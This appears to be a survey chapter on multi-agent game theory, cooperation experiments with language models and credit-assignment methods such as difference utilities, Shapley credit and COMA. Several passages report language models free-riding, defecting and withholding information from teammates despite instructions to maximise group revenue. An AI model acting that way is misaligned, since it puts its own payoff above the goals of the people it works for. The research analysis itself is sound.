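None of the scores predicts the loss. The gap score is −2 for three games with very different losses. The other two scores are highest for the two games in which the worst equilibrium loses more than 90% of the best total.

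A different proposal scores behaviour instead of payoffs. Given what player A does, B's alignment with A is

(A's utility − worst that B could cause) / (best that B could cause − worst that B could cause)

This is the formula for individual capability, except that it scores B's choice by A's utility. At the equilibrium of the traveller's dilemma, the score is 0 because A would get 3 instead of 1 if B named any higher number. The score therefore shows the conflict that correlation misses. But it is 1 when both players go to the worse meeting point, because B can't improve A's outcome by moving alone. It is also undefined when B's choice doesn't affect A's utility, as at the equilibrium of matching pennies.

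Critics replied that this formula rates one outcome, while alignment usually means a tendency to act in someone's interests across many situations, so B could score 1 by accident. Some also thought the question was ill-posed because, if utility is by definition what a player maximises, the payoffs already determine how far the players' interests agree. Others answered that a player can have preferences and fail to act on them. Sourbut and colleagues accommodate both views by measuring alignment from the payoffs and capability from how the agents play.

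## How agents' capabilities change the loss

An agent can become more capable by gaining an action or by choosing better among the actions it already has. Either change can raise or lower the global utility W. Gaining or losing an action can also change the best attainable W, so the loss can stay at zero while W falls.

### Removing an action

In the shared store at γ = 0.6, both agents take, each gets 2, and W is 4. Suppose the action Take is removed from agent 1. Agent 2 still takes, and W rises to 4.29, but agent 1's payoff falls from 2 to 1.43. If Take is removed from both agents, W is 5 and the loss disappears. Agent 1 would refuse to give up Take alone, although both agents would gain from a rule that removed it from both.

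The same rule lowers W at γ = 0.4, from 4 to 3.75 if one agent loses Take and to 3.33 if both do. When only agent 1 loses Take at γ = 0.6, it loses 0.57 and agent 2 gains 0.86. At γ = 0.4, it loses 0.75 and agent 2 gains only 0.5. Removing an action raises W only if the action's harm to others exceeds its benefit to the agent that uses it, which in the store happens when γ > 1/2. At γ = 0.4, the best attainable W falls by the same amount as W, so the loss is zero whether neither, one or both agents lack Take, even though the agents get less in total when Take is removed.

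In larger games, the sign also depends on what the agent does instead and how the others respond. In Braess's paradox, closing a road makes every traveller better off because the routes they return to cause less congestion.

Removing an action can change W even if no agent was using it. At γ = 0.65, mutual restraint gives a W of 5.71, and agents with memory can sustain it by each threatening to take forever once the other takes. If agent 1 loses Take, it can no longer carry out the threat. Agent 2 then gets 2.96 by always taking and 2.86 by restraining, so it takes, and W falls to 4.44. But if both agents were already taking, W rises from 4 to 4.44. The effect of removing Take therefore depends on which equilibrium the agents were in.

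Memory is also a capability, and it makes mutual restraint possible here. Berthon and colleagues represent limited memory as an automaton with a fixed number of internal states, and prove that such an automaton allows more strategies than recalling the same number of recent game states.

More memory can also reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports how often language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma, when they answered without reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with a history length of 1 and 25% with a length of 80. The decline was uneven, and results at some lengths varied widely between runs. But Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models cooperated almost every time at every length.

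### Choosing better among the same actions

An agent's skill is how well it chooses by its own utility, which the individual capability measure for delegation games records. In the store at γ = 0.6, W is 4 when both agents always choose well, 4.04 when each mistakenly restrains 10% of the time, and 4.29 when each chooses at random. At γ = 0.4, choosing at random lowers W from 4 to 3.75. More skill lowers W at γ = 0.6 and raises it at γ = 0.4, again because of how much taking harms the other agent.

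Taking from the store and holding back are equally easy, so the example omits one effect of skill. In many environments, either cooperation or defection takes practice, and a more capable learner may master a strategy that a weaker one cannot.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found this in two games played on a grid. Each agent had its own small neural network and learned from its own rewards, treating the other agent as part of the environment.

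In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove an agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no reward directly, but removing the other agent lets the shooter collect apples alone. Agents with larger networks fired more often.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. A wolf can catch it alone, but each wolf earns more if both are nearby at the capture. Agents with larger networks cooperated more, making fewer captures alone.

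Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but hitting a moving rival takes aim. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it requires coordination. In both games, agents with larger networks showed more of the harder behaviour, which was defection in the apple game and cooperation in Wolfpack. This difference could not have been predicted from the payoffs, because both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately. The experiment measured aggression and lone captures, which are only indirect evidence about total reward.

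Other changes to the agents had the same effect in both games. Agents that learned from a larger set of past experiences defected less, while those that gave more weight to later rewards defected more. In the shared store, by contrast, valuing later rewards makes mutual restraint possible. In Gathering, the reward for aggression comes later, once the rival is gone, so a patient agent has more reason to shoot.

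### Seven small models and one resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports a reversal that depends on how scarce a resource is. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a resource with capacity C, from 1 to 6. They run on small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, and GPT-2 runs two of them. In the main experiments, each round works as follows:

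1. Each model reads how many agents requested the resource in recent rounds and predicts the next number.
2. Outside code adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the numbers from 0 to C. The total, q, is the forecast probability that demand will fit within capacity.
3. The agent requests a unit with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite.
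4. If at most C agents request, each of them scores 1 and the others score −1. If more than C request, the system overloads and the scores are reversed.

Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | p adapts to results | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | identical | no | no |
| 2 | identical | yes | no |
| 3 | diverse | no | no |
| 4 | diverse | yes | no |
| 5 | diverse | yes | yes |

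Levels 3 to 5 each had 20 runs of 500 rounds, while Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically. With C below 4, level 1 overloaded least and level 2 most. From C = 4 upwards, levels 4 and 5 overloaded least. This reversal near C/N = 0.5, where N is the number of agents, also occurred with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson attributes it to the groups that form at level 5, typically two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Once capacity is large enough for a whole group, its members can all request at the same time without causing an overload.

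At C = 1, the level 5 agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, while the system overloaded in 91.5%. An agent wins an overloaded round by not requesting a unit, so an agent that never requested one would have won 91.5% of the time. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points came from rounds in which the winning agent got nothing from the resource.

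The comparison between levels has a larger problem. The paper's methods section builds level 1 agents to request with probability C/N, so their average demand equals capacity. The other agents know neither C nor N, and nothing sets their average demand to C. A simple calculation for seven agents shows how much this matters:

| C | Overload if each requests with probability C/7 | Overload if each flips a fair coin | Best total score without overload | Best total score with overload |
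|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | −5 | 3 |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 1 | −3 |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 3 | −5 |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 5 | −7 |

Agents that flip a fair coin do worse than level 1 up to C = 3 and better from C = 4, the same reversal Johnson found. Their overload rate at C = 1 is close to the 91.5% measured at level 5. A reversal when capacity is near half the population can therefore occur without intelligence, as long as average demand is about half the population. Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stays at about 3 to 4 even when capacity is larger, which prevents overloads when the resource is abundant but leaves capacity unused. Level 1 overloads in 34% of rounds at C = 6, but on average six of its agents request a unit.

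The last two columns of the table show that when C is 1 or 2, the agents' total score is highest when demand exceeds capacity by one. An overload in these cases may not be a loss if W is the total score. But if W counts overloads, the designer has given the agents utilities that conflict with W, and agents that learn to raise their scores have little reason to avoid overloads.

The levels are also a poor measure of intelligence in the usual sense, because the models' weights never change and an agent adapts only when outside code adjusts p. The groups come from a separate program in which agents build up loyalty to a group or defect from it, and Johnson acknowledges that agents might not form such groups on their own. The comparison between levels 4 and 5 is better controlled because both used the same random seeds, so it is good evidence about the effect of this grouping rule. With 15 agents,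 adding groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

Johnson, who discloses co-founding a consultancy on AI deployment, recommends identical cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two charging stations, and diverse learning agents if there are five stations. To match level 1, the cheap software would need the number of cars and the number of stations. A designer who has those numbers could also give them to the more sophisticated agents.

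### Larger models in the same game

Johnson cites an earlier experiment, from *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), as evidence that the overloads are not due to the models being small. That experiment used larger commercial models and told them both the number of agents, N, and the capacity, C. With N = 4 and C = 2, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Agents that request independently with probability C/N = 1/2 would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

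Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason alike and so act at the same time. If each agent requests with probability p and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With four agents and p = 1/2, the variance in the number of requests is 1 if the agents act independently and 4 if they always act together. But correlation alone cannot produce an overload rate of 72.5%. An overload requires at least three requests, so if average demand were 2, overloads could occur in at most two thirds of rounds. The larger models' average demand must therefore also have exceeded 2.

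The evidence that size caused the difference is weak because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, their runs also varied in the personalities given in the prompts and in how the agents randomised. Personality had a large effect. When three agents running on large models competed for one unit, the overload rate was 25% if the prompts described them all as cautious and 89% if they described them all as optimistic.

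The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. At that rate, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper places 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models in a behavioural group whose members took part in one in only about 21% of rounds on average.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, offer a more direct test of skill. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and its members share it equally. If all seven are in one pool, a contributed token yields 1.6 tokens for the group but only about 0.23 for the contributor.

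Agents also choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, each agent gets 20 more tokens, which it can keep or spend on rewarding and punishing others. Each token spent on a reward adds one to the recipient's payoff. Each token spent on punishment removes three from the punished agent's payoff, so the group loses four in total.

The table shows the results, with free-riding defined as contributing five tokens or fewer:

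| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

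The first four models, which do not reason before answering, contributed more than the reasoning models. o1-mini wrote, when explaining its choices, that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Its free-riding persisted when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the multiplier or the cost of punishment, but fell from 69% to 46% in a run where they described the game as a community project.

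The payoffs are less clear-cut. GPT-4o-mini contributed much more than o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort, but earned less. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more and earned less. Its ratio of punishments to rewards also rose, which may explain the fall in payoffs. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found less cooperation among reasoning models. It tested groups of four with every possible mix of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Over time, groups with o1 cooperated less and made smaller collective gains, even when only some members were o1.

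More recent models do not show a general decline in cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. On average, the older models cooperated 43% to 57% of the time, and the newer ones 52% to 57%. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% of the time with an exploitative one.

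De Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and the newer ones always did. In this game, more skill removes a loss, because an agent that understands its own interest also does what is best for the group. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when a partner can no longer retaliate, GPT-5.2 always defected against a generous partner, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated. All partners followed fixed scripts. The study cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the model generations also differed in training.

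Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is a cleaner test. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and included two such comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% to 40% of the time with or without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it.

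The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than size or reasoning did. Cooperation fell from one generation to the next among OpenAI's small models and rose among Google's. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its small ones, but the larger ones faced only scripted opponents while the small ones also played against other models, which may explain part of the gap.

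Models can fail to help each other even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by other copies, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Sending information was free and did not affect the sender's own revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect play would, the weaker o3-mini 50%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro 79%. General capability had almost no correlation with performance across the eight models tested (r = 0.16), although that is too few models to rule out a moderate relationship.

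Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from lack of skill. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of perfect play, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15%. Gemini-2.5-Flash showed the opposite pattern, reaching 26% when the program answered and 86% when the program made the requests. But o3-mini fell from 50% without automation to 17% when the program made the requests. Some of what looks like withholding may therefore be difficulty in handling so many requests at once.

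## Rewarding each agent for its own contribution

Drivers and firms have their own interests, but a designer who programs the routers in a data network or trains language models as a team can choose what each agent tries to maximise. Wolpert and Tumer point out that such a designer doesn't need auctions or other incentives for honesty, because the agents maximise only the utilities the designer gives them. The task is to write individual utilities that lead learning agents to a high global utility W.

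### Learning from a team reward

The simplest choice is a team reward, where every agent's utility is the global utility W. A team reward is factored, meaning that any change by one agent alone raises its own utility exactly when it raises W. But the larger the team, the harder it is for an agent to learn whether its own action raised W, because everyone else's actions affect W too.

Suppose each of n agents chooses either a useful or a useless action, and each receives W, the number of useful choices, as its reward. One agent's useful choice adds 1 to W. If the others choose at random, their choices make W vary with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2, which is 1 with five agents and 5 with 101. If the agent compares its two actions by their average rewards, it has to try each one about 2(n − 1) times for the difference to be twice its standard error. That is 8 times with five agents and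 200 times with 101.

### The difference utility

The difference utility subtracts what W would have been without the agent's contribution:

Dᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ is the list of the other agents' actions, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. In the example above, if the default is the useless action, Dᵢ is 1 for a useful choice and 0 for a useless one, whatever the others do, so the agent can tell which action is better after trying each once.

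Wolpert and Tumer call this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. They prove that it is factored. Suppose agent i switches from aᵢ to bᵢ while the others keep their actions. Then

Dᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(a) = [W(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [W(a) − W(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] = W(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(a)

The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so when the agent changes its action, its utility and W rise or fall together by the same amount.

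Since the changes are equal, a difference utility has the same equilibria as a team reward, including any bad ones, although in some classes of games W has a guaranteed minimum at equilibrium. The advantage of a difference utility is that agents can learn from it faster.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this advantage in a version of Brian Arthur's bar problem. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors adds x·e^(−x/6) to W, an amount that is highest at six visitors. Each agent keeps an estimate of its reward for every night and over time picks the night with the highest estimate more often.

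Agents with the team reward eventually reached the best W, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference utility. In a version where only one night counted, they needed 1,250 weeks, more than four times as long. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports that, after 2,000 weeks, the team reward worked well with few agents but less well as their number grew.

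Both papers also tested a reward that splits each night's total equally among its visitors. These rewards add up to W, but W fell as the agents learned, because they kept joining nights that were already full. Under the formula, a seventh visitor lowers a night's total by about 0.03 but still receives a share of 0.31. In a typical week, the agents spread out evenly, with about 24 per night, and W was about 3.

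With the difference utility, six nights had six visitors each, the other 132 agents all went on the remaining night, and W was about 13. The crowded night added almost nothing to W, but any agent that switched to another night would have lowered W and received a negative difference utility.

The same change of utility would prevent the loss in the six-traveller example of Braess's paradox. The first traveller to take the new road saves 2 but adds 26 to the total cost, and a difference utility counts the 26. (A toll can have the same effect on drivers who have interests of their own.)

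### The shared store with difference utilities

In the shared store at γ = 0.6, the sum of the agents' returns, W, is 5 if both agents restrain, 4.29 if one takes and 4 if both take. With Restrain as the default action, an agent that restrains has a difference utility of 0. An agent that takes has a difference utility of 4.29 − 5 = −0.71 if the other restrains, and 4 − 4.29 = −0.29 if the other also takes.

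| Utility and choice | Other agent restrains | Other agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Own return, Restrain | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| Own return, Take | 2.86 | 2.00 |
| Difference utility, Restrain | 0 | 0 |
| Difference utility, Take | −0.71 | −0.29 |

Restraint is now the better choice in both cases, so both agents restrain and the loss falls from 1 to 0. If the default were Take, restraint would score 0.71 or 0.29 and taking would score 0, so both agents would still restrain.

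At γ = 0.9, taking scores −14.55 or −1.45, so mutual taking is no longer an equilibrium, as it was when each agent maximised its own return. At γ = 0.4, taking scores 0.42 or 0.25, so both agents empty the store, which maximises W at that discount factor.

These scores require a model of the store, because they include how long it would have lasted if the agent had shown restraint. Wolpert and Tumer also have a version for long histories that needs no such model. It starts from a record of what happened, sets everything the agent's action affected to zero, and evaluates W on the edited record. The proof holds even if the edited record describes a history that couldn't occur, provided that nothing left in the record depends on the agent's action.

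### Signal and noise

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* defines learnability as a ratio of signal to noise:

learnability = (sensitivity of Uᵢ to agent i's own state) / (sensitivity of Uᵢ to the other agents' states)

Sensitivity is the size of the gradient, or how fast the utility changes with small changes in the state. In the bar problem, the learnability of the difference utility is about 11 times that of the team reward. Subtracting W without agent i leaves the numerator of learnability unchanged, because the subtracted term does not depend on agent i. But it removes from the denominator the effects of other agents' actions that are unrelated to agent i, such as how many of them visit on the other six nights.

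Learnability is infinite if an agent's utility depends only on its own action. Such a utility can be factored only if W ranks the agent's actions in the same order whatever the other agents do. The store meets this condition at γ = 0.6, where a reward of 1 for restraining and 0 for taking would be both factored and free of noise.

Suppose two routers each choose between a shared link and a private one. Total cost is lowest when exactly one of them uses the shared link, so each router should use it only if the other does not. No utility that depends only on a router's own choice can reflect this. Tumer and Wolpert show in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that, in general, a system usually cannot both be factored and have infinite learnability for every agent.

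They therefore look for the most learnable utility among those that subtract from W a term depending only on the other agents. Under some approximations, the answer is the aristocrat utility, which compares the agent's action with its average action instead of a fixed default:

Aᵢ(a) = W(a) − Σ pᵢ(a′ᵢ) W(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, and pᵢ(a′ᵢ) is the weight of each. In the store, with equal weights, if the other agent restrains, restraining scores 0.36 and taking scores −0.36. If the other agent takes, the scores are 0.14 and −0.14. The aristocrat utility is harder to compute than the wonderful life utility because it requires the value of W for every action the agent could have taken.

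Tumer and Wolpert compared these utilities on a problem with 100 to 1,000 faulty measuring devices. One agent per device decides whether to include it, and the goal is a subset whose errors average to nearly zero. With 100 devices, agents with the aristocrat utility did best, and those with the team reward struggled to learn. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility did about twenty times better than a simple search that kept the best random change. It was also the only method that gained more from extra devices than random choice did. The wonderful life utility did not, so the choice of what to subtract can matter a lot.

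### Routing experiments

Wolpert and Tumer tested difference utilities on simulated data networks with 5 to 18 routers. The cost of passing through a router depended on its average load over a recent period. They compared two methods, averaging the results over 20 runs:

- **Shortest-path routing.** Each router knew the recent load on every router in the network and sent its packets along the path that was cheapest for those packets.
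- **Learning with difference utilities.** Each router saw only the loads on its outgoing links. For each destination, it learned from the total cost of current traffic minus what that cost would have been without any traffic to that destination. To choose a link, it looked up the most similar past situation and assumed that the result would be the same.

They ran both methods before and after adding links to four kinds of network. The table shows the average cost per packet at one traffic level for each network. Hex is the network from the six-traveller example.

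| Network | Packets from each source | Shortest path, before and after | Learners, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootes | 2, 1 | 8.07, 10.40 | 8.07, 7.88 |
| Hex | 4 | 72.0, 87.4 | 72.3, 73.4 |
| Butterfly | 3, 2, 1 | 81.8, 99.5 | 82.5, 81.0 |
| Ray | 4, 4 | 165.4, 197.7 | 166.0, 165.6 |

Across all 26 combinations of network, cost function and traffic level, the added links raised the cost in 18 cases under shortest-path routing and in 5 under the learners. Wolpert and Tumer report costs up to 32% higher under shortest-path routing, which matches the Bootes row above, but their results for lighter traffic on that network show a gap of 41% (8.35 compared with 5.93).

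In these runs, however, a version of the algorithm that knew the load on every router made some of the decisions, as a substitute for better learning and exploration. Without this help, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on a Hex network and worse on a Ray network, where more routers have a choice of links. On the Bootes and Butterfly networks, they needed very little help. The experiments therefore show that a better utility can avoid Braess's paradox, but not that simple learners can always do so with local information alone. They also don't include a team reward, so the bar problem is better evidence of the utility's advantage over one.

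### Counterfactual baselines in deep reinforcement learning

Difference utilities, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls difference rewards, raise two practical problems. Someone has to choose the default action, and each agent needs its own simulation of what would have happened without it. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed both with a method called COMA. During training, COMA uses one central critic, a neural network that estimates the team's return Q(s, a) from the state and the joint action. It scores agent i's action by

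Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

where πᵢ(a′ᵢ) is the probability that the agent would have chosen a′ᵢ. This is the aristocrat utility with the agent's own policy as the weights and the critic's estimate in place of W. The network outputs the values of all of one agent's actions at once, so the comparison needs no extra simulation.

Using the agent's own policy creates a difficulty, because the average it is compared with changes as it learns. Foerster and colleagues show that this doesn't bias policy-gradient learning. Write b for the subtracted average, which does not depend on the action the agent actually chose. Its expected contribution to the gradient is

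−Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ) b = −b ∇Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) = −b ∇1 = 0

since the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting b therefore reduces noise without changing the direction in which the agent learns on average.

"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA in small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and saw only what was within firing range. All agents shared one reward, based mainly on damage dealt and damage taken. The most similar method in the comparison used the same kind of critic but subtracted the estimated value of the state, which is the same for every agent. On the four maps, COMA won 87% of battles to this method's 83%, 81% to 71%, 82% to 76%, and 47% to 39%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on every map except the one where COMA won 82%, so much of the evidence for an advantage is that COMA won more often on all four.

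### Teams of language models

A team of language models often produces one final answer, and a single score for that answer shows little about which model helped. In late 2025, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* described giving each model individual credit when training such teams as an open challenge. Several methods followed in 2026, differing mainly in what they compare an agent's contribution with.

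**Removing an agent.** In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's reward is based on the team's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. The Thinker gets no credit if the Solver would have been right anyway, whereas a shared reward would reinforce whatever the Thinker wrote.

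On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points (5 to 11 more correct answers) over a shared reward for the four models tested with one training algorithm. On the AMC23 competition problems, the change ranged from −12.5 to +15 points. With another training algorithm, one model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so these results are weak evidence of a general improvement.

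**Replacing a message.** Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, compare a message with others that the same agent could have written. Their method, C3, works as follows:

1. It stops a run at the point where an agent is about to write.
2. It samples several alternative messages from that agent.
3. It lets the rest of the team continue from each alternative to a final score, usually more than once.
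4. It credits each message with its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives.

This is close to an aristocrat utility estimated from samples, except that the agents further along can respond to the new message.

C3 improved a two-agent team more than removing an agent did in Li and colleagues' experiments, though the models and training set-ups differed. With C3, the team averaged 82.8% on MATH500 over five training runs, compared with 74.5% when every message in a run shared one score and 69.3% with a learned critic. On easier school problems, C3 and the shared score tied at 93.4%.

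These results are for answers of at most 512 tokens (short pieces of text). With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 raised the starting model's average score on four tests by 2.26 points, and the critic method raised it by 1.17. Each figure comes from a single trained model. At that limit, C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic method, because it regenerates only the messages after the point in question.

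Chen and colleagues also measured how well a critic can replace actual re-runs. They used 16 fresh re-runs per message to produce a reference ranking of the alternatives. C3's rankings from 4 re-runs had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Critics like COMA's avoid re-runs, but for language models they can be considerably less accurate.

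**Averaging over all subgroups.** The Shapley value gives an agent its average contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses it because methods that score whole runs struggle to separate the agents' contributions. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, tested Shapley credit on teams that search a set of documents for pairs of contradictory statements. The team's score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported pairs that are correct) with recall (the share of correct pairs that the team reports). After 40 training steps, the results on new documents were:

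| Reward | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 8 agents | Precision, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.5% | 33.3% | 19.5% | 33.9% |
| Each agent's own success | 7.7% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Team reward | 10.9% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Shapley credit | 15.9% | 58.4% | 20.1% | 49.7% |

The fall in precision under the team reward does not by itself show that credit assignment failed, because the designer's objective was F1, and a claim that lowers precision can still raise F1. As He and colleagues prove, adding a claim raises the expected F1 whenever its probability of being correct is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 10.5%, even a claim with a 6% chance of being correct is worth reporting. The team reward raised F1 slightly with four agents but lowered it by 3.7 points with eight, which fits the expectation that a team reward is harder to learn from in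 a larger team. Shapley credit did best at both sizes, but with eight agents its gain over no training was only 0.6 points.

Shapley credit handles duplicated work differently from a difference utility. If two agents report the same correct pair, removing either one doesn't change W, so both have a difference utility of 0 for it, whereas Shapley credit splits the reward between them. Shapley credit therefore isn't factored, because an agent can gain half the credit for a finding by repeating a teammate's claim, which adds nothing to W.

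Designers can also use counterfactual credit without changing a model's weights. The method in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) replays a team's behaviour with and without a request for information and uses the difference to choose between revised prompts.

### Tasks that need several agents at once

A difference utility measures the effect of one agent's change at a time, so it doesn't help when W rises only if several agents change together. Suppose W in the shared store is the smaller of the two returns, still with γ = 0.6 and Restrain as the default. Taking then scores −1.07 if the other agent restrains and 0.57 if the other agent takes. Mutual taking therefore remains an equilibrium, with a W of 2 instead of the 2.5 from mutual restraint.

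The difference utility also doesn't fix the climbing game, where agents that start by choosing at random avoid the best joint action because a mismatch there carries a penalty of 30. It subtracts the same average from all of an agent's actions, so the safe action still looks best.

When a task cannot succeed without a particular agent, that agent's difference utility may add no information beyond the team's score. Li and colleagues reward the Solver with a mixture of the team's score and the Solver's score alone, rather than the difference utility, because removing the Solver leaves no answer to score. If a missing answer scored 0, the Solver's difference utility would equal the team's score.

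Agents that copy one another cause a more serious failure. Wolpert and colleagues changed the bar problem so that each leader had two followers, who always went on the same night as the leader. Suppose W is 10 if all three go on Monday and 1 if all three go on Tuesday. With only the two followers, W is 10 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. If the leader's difference utility removes only the leader and keeps the followers in place, it is 10 − 10 = 0 for Monday and 1 − 0 = 1 for Tuesday, so the leader chooses Tuesday, the worse night. The proof of factoredness does not apply because the subtracted term still depends on the leader's choice, through the followers.

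Wolpert and colleagues chose the rewards in their experiment so that leaders who maximised their difference utilities would drive global utility, W, to its minimum. They solved this by treating each leader and its two followers as one unit and removing all three together when calculating the difference utility. A program that looked for agents with correlated attendance found these groups after 500 weeks, and W quickly rose to its maximum. This method works when the links between agents are strong enough to show up in the data.

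### Choosing what to compare with

Any fixed default gives a factored utility, but some defaults make learning harder than others. In the bar problem, if the default is to stay at home, an agent's difference utility depends only on attendance on the night it chose. If the default is to go on Monday, it also depends on Monday's attendance, which adds noise. Wolpert and Tumer report that the default can affect performance, but that over a wide range of defaults it does not affect whether the method beats a team reward.

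With language models, using an empty message to stand in for an agent's contribution raises a further problem, because the rest of the team might never normally see one. The next agent may then do badly because its input is strange, and the missing agent gets credit for preventing a problem that its removal created. Chen and colleagues prove that more re-runs cannot remove this bias. The bias is the same for every message an agent could have written at that point, so it does not change how those messages rank, but it does distort comparisons between agents or between different points in a run. Replacing the empty message with alternatives sampled from the agent itself avoids the problem.

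### The cost of counterfactual evaluation

With n agents, exact difference utilities need up to n extra evaluations of W for each joint action. Exact Shapley values need a score for every subgroup, which means 16 scores with four agents and 256 with eight. This takes little computation for He and colleagues, who can score any subgroup by combining claims its members have already made. It would take much more if each subgroup had to do the task again. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the computation C3's approach needs grows with the length of a run and the number of messages.

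A fixed budget of re-runs therefore runs out quickly. With eight re-runs per problem spread over five decision points, C3 has fewer than two alternatives at each point and so has nothing to compare. Even with 16 re-runs at a single point, its ranking of the alternatives can be mostly noise. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs in half and measured the correlation between the two halves' rankings of the first agent's messages. It was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten.

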